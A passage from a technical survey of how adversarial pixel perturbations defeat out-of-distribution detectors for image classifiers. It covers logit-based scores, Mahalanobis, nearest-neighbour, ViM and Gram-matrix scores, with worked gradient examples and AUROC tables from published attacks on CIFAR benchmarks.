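\nabla \log S_{\text{ODIN}} \approx \frac{1}{T}\Big(\nabla z_m - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \nabla z_k\Big)
$$

This pushes the top logit above the average logit.

### A worked example

Suppose a CIFAR-10 network gives all ten classes a logit of 0 for some outlier, so each class has a softmax probability of 0.1. Suppose also that one logit is a linear function of the pixel values near this image, with an average gradient magnitude of 0.05 per pixel value. Changing a single pixel value from black to full brightness would then move the logit by only 0.05 on average.

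An attacker who shifts each of the 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 in the helpful direction raises the logit by

$$
3072 \times 0.05 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 4.8
$$

The table shows what happens to the scores if the other nine logits stay at 0 (GEN uses γ = 0.1).

| Budget | Top logit | MSP | Energy score | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 2.3 | −7.9 |
| 2/255 | 1.2 | 0.27 | 2.5 | −7.8 |
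| 4/255 | 2.4 | 0.55 | 3.0 | −7.5 |
| 8/255 | 4.8 | 0.93 | 4.9 | −6.3 |

The increase in MSP from 0.10 to 0.93 can't be compared directly with the increase in the energy score from 2.3 to 4.9, because the two scores have different scales. What matters is whether the outlier scores higher than the ID images. In the example from Liu, Owens and colleagues, the house number's energy score was 4.1 below that of the CIFAR-10 image. The house number's MSP is already 0.99, so its energy score rises almost one for one with its top logit. With the gradient assumed here, a budget of 7/255 would close the gap.

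Real networks are only locally linear, and a perturbation that raises one logit also changes the others. PGD can use this to lower the other logits when doing so moves the score in the direction the attacker wants.

### Saturation and temperature

MSP cannot exceed 1 and barely rises as it nears that limit, whereas the energy score has no upper limit. With nine logits again set to 0, the next table shows how fast each score rises as the top logit increases. GEN uses γ = 0.1, and ODIN uses T = 1,000 without its input shift.

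| Top logit | MSP | Slope of MSP | Slope of energy | Slope of GEN | Slope of ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.00009 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.00009 |
| 20 | 1.0000 | 0.00000002 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.00009 |

ODIN's slope is tiny but steady, which is enough for PGD. MSP's slope collapses toward zero, and in the last row standard single-precision arithmetic rounds MSP to exactly 1. GEN uses the same probabilities as MSP but flattens far more slowly, because raising a tiny probability to the power 0.1 makes it much larger. Attack code for GEN should compute 1 − F_m by adding up the other classes' probabilities, because the term (1 − F_m)^(γ−1) becomes infinite if the computer rounds F_m to 1.

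Saturation of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) gives little protection against attacks that raise the score. Outliers that the detector catches usually start with moderate confidence, where the gradient is still large enough to guide the attack, and the attack has succeeded by the time MSP flattens out.

Temperature changes what the two scores measure. With a large T, the softmax score is approximately

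$$
\frac{1}{K - \frac{K-1}{T}\,U}, \qquad U = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \ne m}(z_m - z_k)
$$

where U is the average gap between the top logit and the others. All scores then lie just above 1/K, but their order follows U, which does not saturate. Liang and colleagues found that detection improves as T grows and then levels off beyond about 100.

The energy score with a temperature is T log Σ e^(z_k/T), where z_k are the logits. As T approaches 0, it becomes the maximum logit. When T is large, it is close to T log K plus the average of all the logits, so it barely reflects how far the top logit exceeds the others. This explains why Liu, Owens and colleagues found that higher temperatures made ID images and outliers harder to tell apart, and why they recommend T = 1. In both cases, temperature changes only the weights with which the logits' gradients enter the score, not how sensitive the logits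 are to the pixels.

### Why ODIN's own perturbation is no defence

ODIN's input shift works like a single attack step of size η. It raises the logarithm of the softmax score by about η times the sum of the absolute values of that logarithm's gradient with respect to the pixels. Liang and colleagues observed that this sum tends to be larger for in-distribution images than for outliers, even when both start with the same softmax score.

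An attacker can undo this advantage because the sum depends on the gradient at the image the detector receives, and the attacker chooses that image. The shift also cannot reverse an attack that raises the score, because it pushes every score upwards.

If an attacker has lowered an ID image's score, the shift raises it again, but not far enough. At η = 0.0012, or about 0.3/255, the shift would recover 15% of the damage from an attack at 2/255 and 4% at 8/255 if the score changed linearly. A larger η would recover more by the same estimate, but Liang and colleagues searched values up to 0.004 (about 1/255) and found that too large a shift harms detection even on unaltered images.

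Stoica and colleagues suggest that ODIN's upward step gives it some incidental robustness against score-raising attacks. Their measurements support this only weakly.

### Undefended detectors under PGD

Stoica and colleagues attacked five detectors (MSP, energy, GEN, ODIN and fDBD) as undefended baselines for their smoothing defence. They used OpenOOD's trained ResNet-18 networks and averaged the results over three training runs. Each attack took 40 PGD steps along the gradient of the base score. The outliers came from the six datasets that OpenOOD pairs with each CIFAR benchmark.

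The detector fDBD, by Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, uses the feature vector h as well as the logits. Its score is

$$
S_{\text{fDBD}} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \ne m}\frac{z_m - z_k}{\lVert w_m - w_k\rVert\;\lVert h - \mu\rVert}
$$

where w_k contains the last layer's weights for class k and μ is the average feature vector of the training images. The logit gap divided by the first norm is the distance that h would have to move before class k drew level with the predicted class. Liu and Qin found that ID images tend to lie farther from these boundaries than outliers do. Because the distance also grows as h moves away from the training average, they divide by the second norm to compare like with like. On unaltered images, with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, they report an average AUROC of 94.2%, against 90.1% for MSP and 91.8% for energy.

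The next table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset. "Raise" means the attack perturbs the outliers, and "lower" means it perturbs the ID images.

| Detector | Raise, 2/255 | Raise, 4/255 | Raise, 8/255 | Lower, 2/255 | Lower, 4/255 | Lower, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 57.8% | 25.1% | 3.8% | 68.4% | 48.7% | 27.9% |
| Energy | 55.2% | 22.9% | 3.2% | 72.3% | 51.2% | 20.8% |
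| GEN | 56.9% | 24.1% | 3.5% | 72.0% | 52.4% | 26.0% |
| ODIN | 52.6% | 25.9% | 5.6% | 69.1% | 50.4% | 24.8% |
| fDBD | 69.5% | 43.5% | 17.9% | 76.2% | 58.9% | 35.5% |

Without an attack, MSP's AUROC on this benchmark is about 90%, averaged over the six outlier sets in Zhang and colleagues' results. Under score-raising attacks, MSP, energy and GEN stay within 3 points of one another at every budget. Energy and GEN were designed to improve on MSP, but here they do slightly worse. The similarity fits the gradients above, since all three scores rise when one logit increases relative to the others.

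Under score-raising attacks, the fDBD detector's AUROC is 12 to 18 points higher than MSP's. At 2/255 it rejects 21% of the attacked outliers at the 95% threshold, while the other four reject 6 to 7%. One likely reason is the second norm that fDBD divides by. An attack can raise the energy score by making the feature vector longer, but for fDBD this increases the denominator along with the logit gaps, so the attack has to turn the feature vector towards a class. Part of the advantage may also come from an objective that is harder for PGD to optimize. At 8/255 the difference has no practical value, because fDBD accepts 99.6% of the outliers. Distance to a boundary in feature space is a poor guide to how many pixels an attacker has to change, or by how much.

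With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, AUROC is generally lower:

| Detector | Raise, 2/255 | Raise, 4/255 | Raise, 8/255 | Lower, 2/255 | Lower, 4/255 | Lower, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 43.1% | 21.8% | 5.7% | 49.7% | 32.4% | 18.5% |
| Energy | 47.4% | 22.7% | 5.2% | 48.8% | 20.5% | 2.1% |
| GEN | 47.0% | 23.3% | 5.9% | 49.9% | 23.2% | 3.7% |
| ODIN | 52.8% | 31.4% | 10.9% | 54.0% | 27.8% | 4.8% |
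| fDBD | 51.2% | 30.4% | 11.0% | 54.7% | 32.9% | 11.0% |

MSP starts lower here, at about 79% without an attack, so a change of 2/255 is enough to push it below chance, whether the attack raises or lowers scores. fDBD no longer leads and does about as well as ODIN under score-raising attacks.

The CIFAR-100 results are also the best evidence for ODIN's incidental robustness. At 4/255, its AUROC is 31.4% under score-raising attacks and 27.8% under score-lowering attacks. (Stoica and colleagues swap these two figures in their text, but their table gives them in this order, which fits their argument.) On CIFAR-10, however, ODIN does better under score-lowering attacks than under score-raising ones at every budget, and it is the weakest of the five against score-raising attacks at 2/255.

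On CIFAR-10, attacks that raise the outliers' scores do more damage than attacks that lower the ID scores, for every detector and budget. The same is true on CIFAR-100 at 2/255, but at 8/255 lowering the ID scores does more damage to energy, GEN and ODIN. This may be because the network is less sure of its predictions on CIFAR-100 ID images, so the top class has a smaller lead over the others and an attack can erase it more easily. In the experiments of Liu, Owens and colleagues, a network of another design misclassified 5% of CIFAR-10 test images and 24% of CIFAR-100 test images.

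MSP is the exception on CIFAR-100. At 8/255, lowering the ID scores leaves it with an AUROC of 18.5%, compared with 3.7% for GEN, although both scores depend only on the softmax probabilities. Saturation may be the cause, since the MSP attack may barely move images that start with near-certain predictions. Or, because the attack pushes down only the leading class, it may alternate between two classes without spreading the probability over many. In either case, MSP's apparent robustness would partly reflect a weakness of the attack. A simple test would be to optimize the images against GEN and then score them with MSP.

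AUROC and FPR95 can also rank detectors differently. On CIFAR-10, under score-lowering attacks at 2/255, energy has a higher AUROC than MSP (72% against 68%) but a worse FPR95 (83% against 74%). FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring 5% of ID images, so a detector can still rank most images correctly and have a poor FPR95 if the attack greatly lowers the scores of a small group of ID images.

### Different features with the same energy

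Detectors that use only logits have another weakness that does not involve pixel perturbations. Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, in *FEVER-OOD* (2025), point out that two images can have very different feature vectors and the same energy score. The last layer computes the logits as a weighted sum of the features, z = Wᵀh, plus constants. If two feature vectors differ by a vector d with Wᵀd = 0, their logits, and therefore their energy scores, are identical.

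Suppose a network has three features and two classes, and the logits are simply the first two features. The feature vectors (3, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 50) both give the logits (3, 0), even though the third feature of the second vector is far outside its normal range. The feature differences that the last layer ignores form its null space. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Isaac-Medina and colleagues, the feature vector has 128 entries and there are ten logits, so the null space has at least 118 dimensions. Energy, MSP, the maximum logit and GEN depend only on the logits, so they cannot detect changes within the null space. The fDBD score partly avoids this problem because its second norm depends on the whole feature vector.

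A milder version of the problem arises outside the null space, where a large feature change in some directions moves the logits only slightly. In the least sensitive of these directions, a feature change of length ℓ moves the logit vector by ℓ times the smallest nonzero singular value of W. The energy score also changes little, because it cannot change by more than the largest change in any single logit.

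Isaac-Medina and colleagues address both problems during training. They insert an extra linear layer that reduces the number of features and add a penalty that increases the smallest singular value. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and a network trained on synthetic outliers, their best combination reduced average FPR95 from 33.7% to 28.2% and raised AUROC from 92.2% to 94.8%. The standard deviation of FPR95 over five runs was between 2 and 4 points.

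It is less clear whether removing the blind spot caused the improvement. Two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one, so feature differences that did not affect the old last layer's output can still disappear in the inserted layer. The best results came from reducing 128 features to 96, which leaves most of the null space. Reducing them to ten, the number of classes, removes the final layer's null space, but without the penalty, FPR95 rose to 37.6% and classification accuracy fell from 95% to 92%. On CIFAR-100 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, reducing the features to the number of classes worked better.

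This blind spot is the opposite of brittleness to pixel changes, where a tiny change in the image has a large effect on the score. Even a large change in an outlier's features along the null space leaves the energy score unchanged, so it doesn't help an attacker evade detection. The blind spot matters for unaltered outliers whose logits happen to match those of an ID image.

A network with no null space could still have logits that rise by 4.8 when every pixel changes by 8/255. The penalty might also help an attacker. Isaac-Medina and colleagues note that increasing the smallest singular value may increase the others too, which would make the energy score respond more strongly to feature changes in every direction. The effect on pixel attacks depends on whether the gap between ID images and outliers also grows, and they tested only unaltered outliers.

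## Feature-distance scores under attack

A score that uses only the logits cannot distinguish the feature vectors (3, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 50) in the earlier example, although the second is far outside the normal range. Feature-distance scores can, because they compare an image's inner activations with data stored from the training images. To pass, an outlier has to resemble the training data in hundreds of features, not just produce one large logit.

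Feature-distance scores often improve detection on unaltered images, but an attacker who alters the pixels can change the features as well as the logits. In Fort's tests, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 lowered the AUROC of one such score, the Mahalanobis distance, from 98% to 41%.

### What each score stores

The table lists five scores, with higher values meaning more in-distribution. The vector h is the feature vector, and E is the energy score.

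| Score | Formula | Stored from the training images |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | $-\min_k D_k$ | Average feature vector of each class, one covariance matrix |
| Relative Mahalanobis | $D_0 - \min_k D_k$ | The same, plus an overall average and covariance matrix |
| k-nearest-neighbour | $-\lVert \hat h - \hat t_{(q)} \rVert$ | Every training feature vector |
| ViM | $E - c\,\lVert R^\top (h-o)\rVert$ | Directions in which features vary little, one scale factor |
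| Gram matrices | $-\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell / \bar\Delta_\ell$ | Normal range of many channel statistics, for each class and layer |

Feature-distance scores vary widely in how much data they store. For a network with 512 features and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis score stores about 270,000 numbers and the nearest-neighbour score stores 25.6 million. An attacker with white-box access has this data too. An attacker who lacks the data can estimate averages and covariances by running images similar to the training set through the same backbone.

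### Mahalanobis distance

The squared Mahalanobis distance from h to class k is

$$
D_k = (h-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_k), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\sum_{i \in \text{class } k}(h_i-\mu_k)(h_i-\mu_k)^\top
$$

where μ_k is the average feature vector of class k and N is the number of training images. The covariance matrix Σ describes how features vary around their class average, pooled over all classes. Multiplying by its inverse gives the most weight to directions in which images of the same class hardly differ.

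Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) proposed the score in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They point out that if the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, and all classes share the same covariance, the class probabilities have the same form as a softmax layer's. Trained features might therefore fit such distributions. To check, they assigned each CIFAR-10 test image to the class with the smallest D_k, which was right for 94.1% of the images, compared with 93.6% for the network's own output.

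With house numbers as the outliers, the score raised AUROC from the softmax baseline's 89.9% to 93.9%. Adding an input shift like ODIN's and combining several layers by logistic regression raised it to 99.1%. Lee and colleagues tuned both additions on examples of the same kind of outlier. Without such examples, AUROC was 95.5%.

To raise the score of an outlier, an attacker reduces D_k for the nearest class. The gradient of D_k is

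$$
\nabla_h D_k = 2\,\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_k), \qquad \nabla_x D_k = 2\,J^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_k)
$$

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. The inverse covariance appears in the gradient as well as in the distance, so the directions that contribute most to an outlier's distance also tell the attacker most clearly how to reduce it.

Suppose a network has two uncorrelated features with within-class variances of 1 and 0.01. The class mean is at the origin, and all other classes are far away.

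| Feature vector | D_k | Gradient of D_k |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 0.5) | 25 | (0, 100) |
| (0, 0.1) | 1 | (0, 20) |

An offset of 0.5 is unremarkable along the first axis but gives a distance of 25 along the second. If the ID features are Gaussian, 95% of ID images have a distance below 6, so the detector easily catches this outlier. Moving the second feature by 0.26 is enough to get below the threshold of 6, and moving it by 0.4 reduces the distance to 1.

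Whether an attacker can make that move depends on J, which the covariance does not describe. A variance of 0.01 means that natural images of the class differ little in this feature, but the feature may still respond strongly to an optimized perturbation. With the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, an average gradient of 0.0042 per pixel value can move a feature by 0.4.

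The same sensitivity makes score-lowering attacks possible. An ID image at the class average reaches the threshold once its second feature moves by 0.25, and its distance keeps growing with the square of the offset. Because the distance has no upper limit, this attack does not stall the way an attack on a saturated softmax can.

An attack can also overshoot by moving an image closer to the class average than typical ID images are. With d features, the average squared distance of Gaussian ID features from their class average is d, so a typical ID image lies well away from that average. In one of Fort's examples, ID images cluster around a distance of 1,000, while the attack reduces the distance of an aeroplane photograph from about 2,800 to about 600. A detector could flag unusually small distances, but an attacker who knew this could stop at 1,000.

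### Two tests with opposite conclusions

Lee and colleagues attacked their own Mahalanobis detector and concluded that it was robust. They optimized images to minimize the distance to a chosen class, first at the second-to-last layer and then at the end of every block of layers. The resulting images looked like random noise, but the classifier assigned them to the chosen class. The detector still separated them from CIFAR-10 test images better than other detectors did, and the input shift was especially helpful.

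Liang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithm for Out-Of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder*, reached the opposite result with networks that Lee and colleagues had released. For every test image, they started from noise and searched for an outlier with the same detection score. AUROC was 50.0% with either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, with or without the input shift. The attack aims to make the ID and outlier scores coincide, not to reverse their order, so an AUROC of 50% is complete success.

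They also tried matching the features at every layer instead of matching the score. Without the input shift, AUROC was 47% for CIFAR-10 and 60% for CIFAR-100. Lee and colleagues had found the shift useful against their own attack, but here it lowered AUROC to 18% and 38%, because it moved the attacked noise images closer to the training data than the real images were.

The score-matching attack shows that the earlier robustness result depended on the choice of attack, but not that an invisible change is enough to defeat the score. Liang, Ma and colleagues limit the perturbation's L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, to 10. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each pixel value by 46/255, almost six times the usual limit of 8/255. They also average the distances over the layers, whereas Lee and colleagues learn a weight for each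 layer.

Chen and colleagues' attack on the complete detector provides the better evidence for small budgets. A budget of 1/255 lowered the detector's AUROC to well below chance on CIFAR-10 and from 71% to 18% on CIFAR-100.

### Subtracting the background distance

The Relative Mahalanobis score subtracts a background distance D_0, which ignores the class labels:

$$
S_{\text{RMD}} = D_0 - \min_k D_k, \qquad D_0 = (h-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1}(h-\mu_0)
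$$

Here μ_0 and Σ_0 are the mean and covariance of all training feature vectors, pooled across classes. Subtracting D_0 is meant to remove the part of an image's distance that comes from features unrelated to its class, leaving the part that shows whether the image fits any class.

For the nearest class k, the gradient of the score with respect to the features is

$$
\nabla_h S_{\text{RMD}} = 2\,\Sigma_0^{-1}(h-\mu_0) - 2\,\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_k)
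$$

An attacker therefore moves the features towards a class average and, where possible, away from the overall average. In some directions the two terms cancel exactly. The overall covariance is the sum of the covariance within classes and the covariance between the class averages:

$$
\Sigma_0 = \Sigma + B, \qquad B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k N_k(\mu_k-\mu_0)(\mu_k-\mu_0)^\top
$$

where N_k is the number of training images in class k. Rescale the features so that Σ becomes the identity matrix. In any direction perpendicular to all the differences between class averages, B is then zero and the class averages coincide with the overall average. Such a direction adds the same amount to D_0 as to every D_k, so it drops out of the score and its gradient. K class averages differ in at most K − 1 directions, so the score depends on no more than K − 1 directions, however many features the network has.

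In the two-feature example, if all classes have the same average along the second axis, the outlier's offset along that axis at (0, 0.5) adds 25 to both D_0 and D_k. The relative score cannot detect this offset, so an attacker gains nothing by reducing it.

Now suppose two equally common classes have averages at 0.5 and −0.5 on the second axis. The overall variance on that axis is 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26. An outlier at 0 lies 0.5 from either class average, so D_k is 25 and D_0 is 0. If an attacker moves it to 0.4, D_k falls to 1 and D_0 rises to 0.6, so the relative distance D_k − D_0 falls from 25 to 0.4. In directions that separate the classes, the relative score is about as easy to attack as the ordinary one.

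Subtracting the background distance can make a score more robust by removing directions that an attacker could use, but only if those directions carry little information about the outliers.

### Steering features towards a stored vector

The k-nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It first scales all feature vectors to length 1, written ĥ for the input and t̂ for a stored vector, and then measures the distance to the q-th closest stored vector. (The name of the score calls this number k, which here stands for a class.) Because all the vectors have the same length, the distance depends only on the angle between them:

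$$
\lVert \hat h - \hat t\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,\hat h^\top \hat t, \qquad \nabla_h(\hat h^\top \hat t) = \frac{\hat t - (\hat h^\top \hat t)\,\hat h}{\lVert h\rVert}
$$

The gradient is perpendicular to the feature vector h, so the attack has to rotate h. An outlier at an angle of 53° to its q-th neighbour has a distance of 0.89. If the detector accepts distances up to 0.45, the attacker has to reduce the angle to 26°.

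The simplest attack picks one stored vector t̂ as a target and follows this gradient towards it. Getting close to one stored vector is not always enough when q is greater than 1, because the target could be an isolated training image. If ρ is the distance from the target to its own q-th neighbour, the triangle inequality gives

$$
\text{distance from } \hat h \text{ to its } q\text{-th neighbour} \;\le\; \lVert \hat h - \hat t\rVert + \rho
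$$

A good target is therefore close to the outlier and surrounded by other training vectors, which makes both terms small. The attacker can rank all stored vectors by the sum of these terms and try the best few. Fixing the target keeps the search from zigzagging when the q-th neighbour changes. An attacker without the stored vectors can target the feature vector of an ID image of their own, which probably lies among the stored ones.

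Liang, Ma and colleagues showed how closely an attack can match features, though they did not test a nearest-neighbour detector. They perturbed a single chest X-ray to match the features of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using 10,000 steps per image and an L2 budget of 5. The backbone was a standard ResNet-18 with 512 features. For most photographs, the average feature error was below 0.1% of the largest feature value, so the network mapped the perturbed X-ray and the photograph to almost the same point in feature space.

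Because these images are larger, a budget of 5 corresponds to an average change of only about 3/255 per pixel value, although an L2 budget lets individual pixels change much more. The softmax baseline still had an AUROC of 64% on the X-rays, which suggests that some of the matches were less close. When the starting image was random noise and the budget was 20, AUROC was 50%.

Features that closely match their target in Euclidean distance should also give a similar nearest-neighbour score, but their Mahalanobis score may still differ. In the two-feature example, a remaining error of 0.3 adds 0.09 to the squared Mahalanobis distance from the class average along the first axis and 9 along the second. An attack on a Mahalanobis detector should therefore weight the errors by the inverse covariance or use the detector's score. This may be why matching features gave less consistent results than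 matching scores.

Liang, Ma and colleagues explain the matches with a counting argument. A feature vector of 512 32-bit numbers can take at most 2^16,384 values, whereas a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels can take 2^1,204,224, so huge numbers of images must share a feature vector. This proves that collisions exist, but the evidence that one of them lies near a given outlier and matches an ID image comes from the experiment.

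### ViM

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, adds a distance to the energy score. It finds the directions in which training features vary least and collects them in the matrix R. The length of the part of h − o that lies in these directions, called the residual, measures how far an image departs from the usual pattern of variation. The origin o comes from the last layer and is the point where the logits are as close to zero as possible. The factor c scales the residual so that, averaged over the training images, it equals the largest logit:

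$$
S_{\text{ViM}} = E - c\,\lVert r\rVert, \qquad r = R^\top(h-o)
$$

A typical training image scores near zero because its energy and its scaled residual are about equal. In the earlier example, if the training images hardly vary in the third feature, (3, 0, 50) has a very large residual, so ViM rejects it, although the energy score would not.

The gradient combines the logit gradients with a term that shrinks the residual:

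$$
\nabla_x S_{\text{ViM}} = \sum_k F_k\,\nabla_x z_k - c\,J^\top \frac{R\,r}{\lVert r\rVert}
$$

Because the score is the energy minus the scaled residual, an attacker can raise it without making the features look normal. Suppose an outlier has an energy of 7 and a scaled residual of 12, which gives a score of −5. Raising the energy to 12 brings the score to 0 without changing the residual. The worked example for logit scores raised one logit by 4.8 with a budget of 8/255, which would close almost all of this gap. PGD can also reduce the residual, so the added distance term may use up some of the attacker's budget but does not block the attack.

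This argument predicts that ViM is vulnerable but not how vulnerable it is compared with other scores. Fort and Liang, Ma and colleagues did not test it.

### Gram matrices

The Gram-matrix detector uses activations from all layers. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, write the activations of layer ℓ as a matrix A_ℓ with one row per channel and one column per image position. They then compute

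$$
G_\ell^{(p)} = \left(A_\ell^{\,p}\,(A_\ell^{\,p})^\top\right)^{1/p}, \qquad p = 1, \dots, 10
$$

with the powers and roots taken entry by entry. For p = 1, each entry shows how strongly two channels are active at the same positions. Higher orders p give more weight to the strongest activations.

For every class, layer, order and entry, the detector stores the smallest and largest values among the training images that the network assigns to that class. A new image gets a deviation for every entry v that falls outside the range for its predicted class:

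$$
\text{deviation} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \min \le v \le \max \\ (\min - v)/|\min| & \text{if } v < \min \\ (v - \max)/|\max| & \text{if } v > \max \end{cases}
$$

For a range of 2 to 4, a value of 5 gives a deviation of 0.25 and a value of 1 gives 0.5. The detector sums the deviations in each layer to get Δ_ℓ, divides Δ_ℓ by its average on held-out ID images, Δ̄_ℓ, and sums the results across layers. A layer with 64 channels has 2,080 distinct entries per order. To save time and memory, Sastry and Oore use the 64 row sums instead, which changes their results by less than half a percentage point.

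This score could be harder to raise than the others. The perturbation has to bring many statistics back into range at once, and the early-layer statistics depend fairly directly on the colours and textures that a small pixel budget is meant to preserve. The statistics also have to fit the predicted class. If the prediction changes during the attack, the detector switches to the new class's ranges and the score jumps. An attacker can avoid these jumps by choosing a class in advance and optimizing the perturbation both to produce that prediction and to fit that class's ranges.

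The attack is also easier because a Gram matrix adds up activations over all positions. It does not record where a pattern occurs, so images with very different layouts can have the same matrix. The attacker also does not need to bring every statistic into range, because only the total deviation has to fall below the threshold, and unseen ID images have some deviations too.

Attacks that lower the score look even easier, because a few statistics can dominate the total. If two channels are almost never active together in images of some class, the stored maximum for that pair might be 0.001. Raising the pair's value to 0.1 in an attacked image adds a deviation of 99.

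Liang, Ma and colleagues attacked the Gram score directly. They first fixed its gradient, because the derivative of a p-th root becomes infinite when an entry is zero. They used higher numerical precision, added a tiny constant inside the root and limited p to 5. Starting from noise, they took 100 steps to match each outlier's score to that of an ID image. With 500 test images each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, AUROC was 50.0% in both cases.

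An attacker with a large enough perturbation budget can therefore match thousands of statistics. But the attack again used noise images and an L2 budget of 10, so it doesn't show whether a photograph altered by at most 8/255 can also evade detection.

### Fort's comparison

Fort compared the softmax baseline (MSP) and the two Mahalanobis scores on the same network. The backbone was ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer that processes an image in patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It had been pretrained on a large image collection and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, which served as the ID dataset. The table gives AUROC when an attack raises the scores of 128 outliers and the largest pixel change is 1/255:

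| Outliers | Score | No attack | 1/255 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 94.28% | 27.48% | 66.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 97.98% | 41.33% | 56.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | Relative Mahalanobis | 97.11% | 71.84% | 25.27 |
| SVHN | Mahalanobis | 99.40% | 34.47% | 64.93 |
| SVHN | Relative Mahalanobis | 97.19% | 43.22% | 53.97 |

With CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the relative score does far better than the other two under attack, and Fort recommends it as a partial remedy that takes little compute. With SVHN house numbers, which are much easier to detect when unaltered, both Mahalanobis scores fall below chance under attack, and the relative score's lead shrinks from 31 points to 9.

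With 128 outliers, the standard error of each AUROC is at most about 4.4 points, so the larger lead of 31 points is very unlikely to be chance. The 9-point lead on SVHN is less certain. Fort also reports results for two networks with a lower input resolution, where the relative score leads by 14 points (70% against 56%, and 69% against 55%). The order is the same, but the size of the lead depends heavily on the network.

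The attack is a bigger concern. Each step changes a pixel value by 0.0003, a size Fort says was chosen arbitrarily. A pixel needs at least 13 steps in the same direction to reach 1/255, where Fort reads off the score, so the figures may reflect fewer than half of the 30 steps. Pixels whose gradients changed sign along the way have not used their full budget by then. A score whose gradient changes direction more often would therefore look more robust than it is.

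Cancellation may partly explain the relative score's lead. ViT-L/16 has 1,024 features and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so the relative score depends on at most 99 directions. The ordinary score also depends on the remaining 925 or more, and an attacker can reduce the distance in all of them. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the relative score does almost as well as the ordinary one, so the directions it drops seem to carry little extra information about these outliers. Dropping them leaves the attacker with fewer ways to raise the score.

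The lower AUROC on unaltered SVHN house numbers (97.2% against 99.4%) is also consistent with cancellation, since far-OOD images probably differ from the training data in some of the directions that cancel. But the same directions cancel whichever outliers the attacker uses, so cancellation alone does not explain why the relative score loses more on SVHN (54 points) than on CIFAR-10 (25 points).

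A feature-matching attack, which works against both Mahalanobis scores, would help show whether the relative score is robust or the original attack searched poorly. If such an attack at 1/255 lowered the relative score's AUROC well below 72%, part of that score's lead would be an artefact of the original attack.

### Whether the ranking holds elsewhere

Other experiments do not consistently reproduce Fort's ranking. When Chen and colleagues tested perturbations of 1/255, the ordinary Mahalanobis detector did much better than the softmax baseline on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With German traffic signs as the ID dataset, it did slightly worse (70% against 73%) and accepted every attacked outlier at the 95% threshold. Even in Fort's work, the ordinary score has a slightly higher AUROC than the relative one (93% against 90%) when the attacker perturbs the original 32-by-32 image instead of the enlarged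 version.

The 2025 results of Lyons Keenan and colleagues go against the relative score more clearly. They applied seven scores to one network that they had trained to resist attacks, with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and a budget of 8/255. The relative score had the lowest AUROC of all seven, with and without an attack:

| Score | No attack | Outliers attacked | ID images attacked | Both attacked |
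|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis | 83.2% | 74.4% | 69.7% | 59.6% |
| MSP | 89.9% | 78.5% | 76.8% | 61.8% |
| Energy | 91.1% | 80.0% | 78.2% | 62.7% |

The attack targeted the softmax output, so an attack better matched to the relative score would only widen the gap between that score and MSP. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest that robust training changes the internal structure on which some scores rely. If so, Fort's ranking may hold for some ordinary networks but be a poor guide for robustly trained ones.

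The 2026 tests by Stoica and colleagues cover ordinary networks but none of the five scores in this section. The most similar score they tested is fDBD, which clearly performed best under score-raising attacks on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100.

Fort's figures also stop at a very small perturbation budget. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) argue that tests at 1/255 are too weak, because images still look the same to a person at 8/255. When they attacked complete detectors at 8/255, almost all the existing defences they tested did worse than chance, including some that had looked robust in earlier tests. The relative score's 72% at 1/255 therefore does not indicate that an ordinary network using this score would withstand an attack at 8/255.

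## Why attacks on the classifier and attacks on the detector give different results

In Fort's test, a budget of 1/255 lowered the Mahalanobis score's AUROC to 41%. Lorenz and colleagues used a budget eight times as large on CIFAR-10 and got 84.5%, the best result among 16 post-hoc detectors. The two findings are compatible because the attacks had different goals. Fort perturbed outliers to raise the detection score. Lorenz and colleagues perturbed ID images to change the predicted class, then tested whether the detector flagged them.

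### What counts as a failure

In a classifier attack, an attacker might alter the pixels of a cat photograph until the network labels it a dog. The attacker ignores the detector, but an operator would still like it to flag the image because the label is wrong.

| | Classifier attack | Score-raising attack | Score-lowering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting image | ID | OOD | ID |
| Attacker's objective | Wrong predicted class | Higher detection score | Lower detection score |
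| Correct verdict | OOD | OOD | ID |
| The detector fails if it | accepts the image | accepts the image | rejects the image |
| AUROC compares | clean ID with attacked ID images | clean ID with attacked OOD images | attacked ID with clean OOD images |

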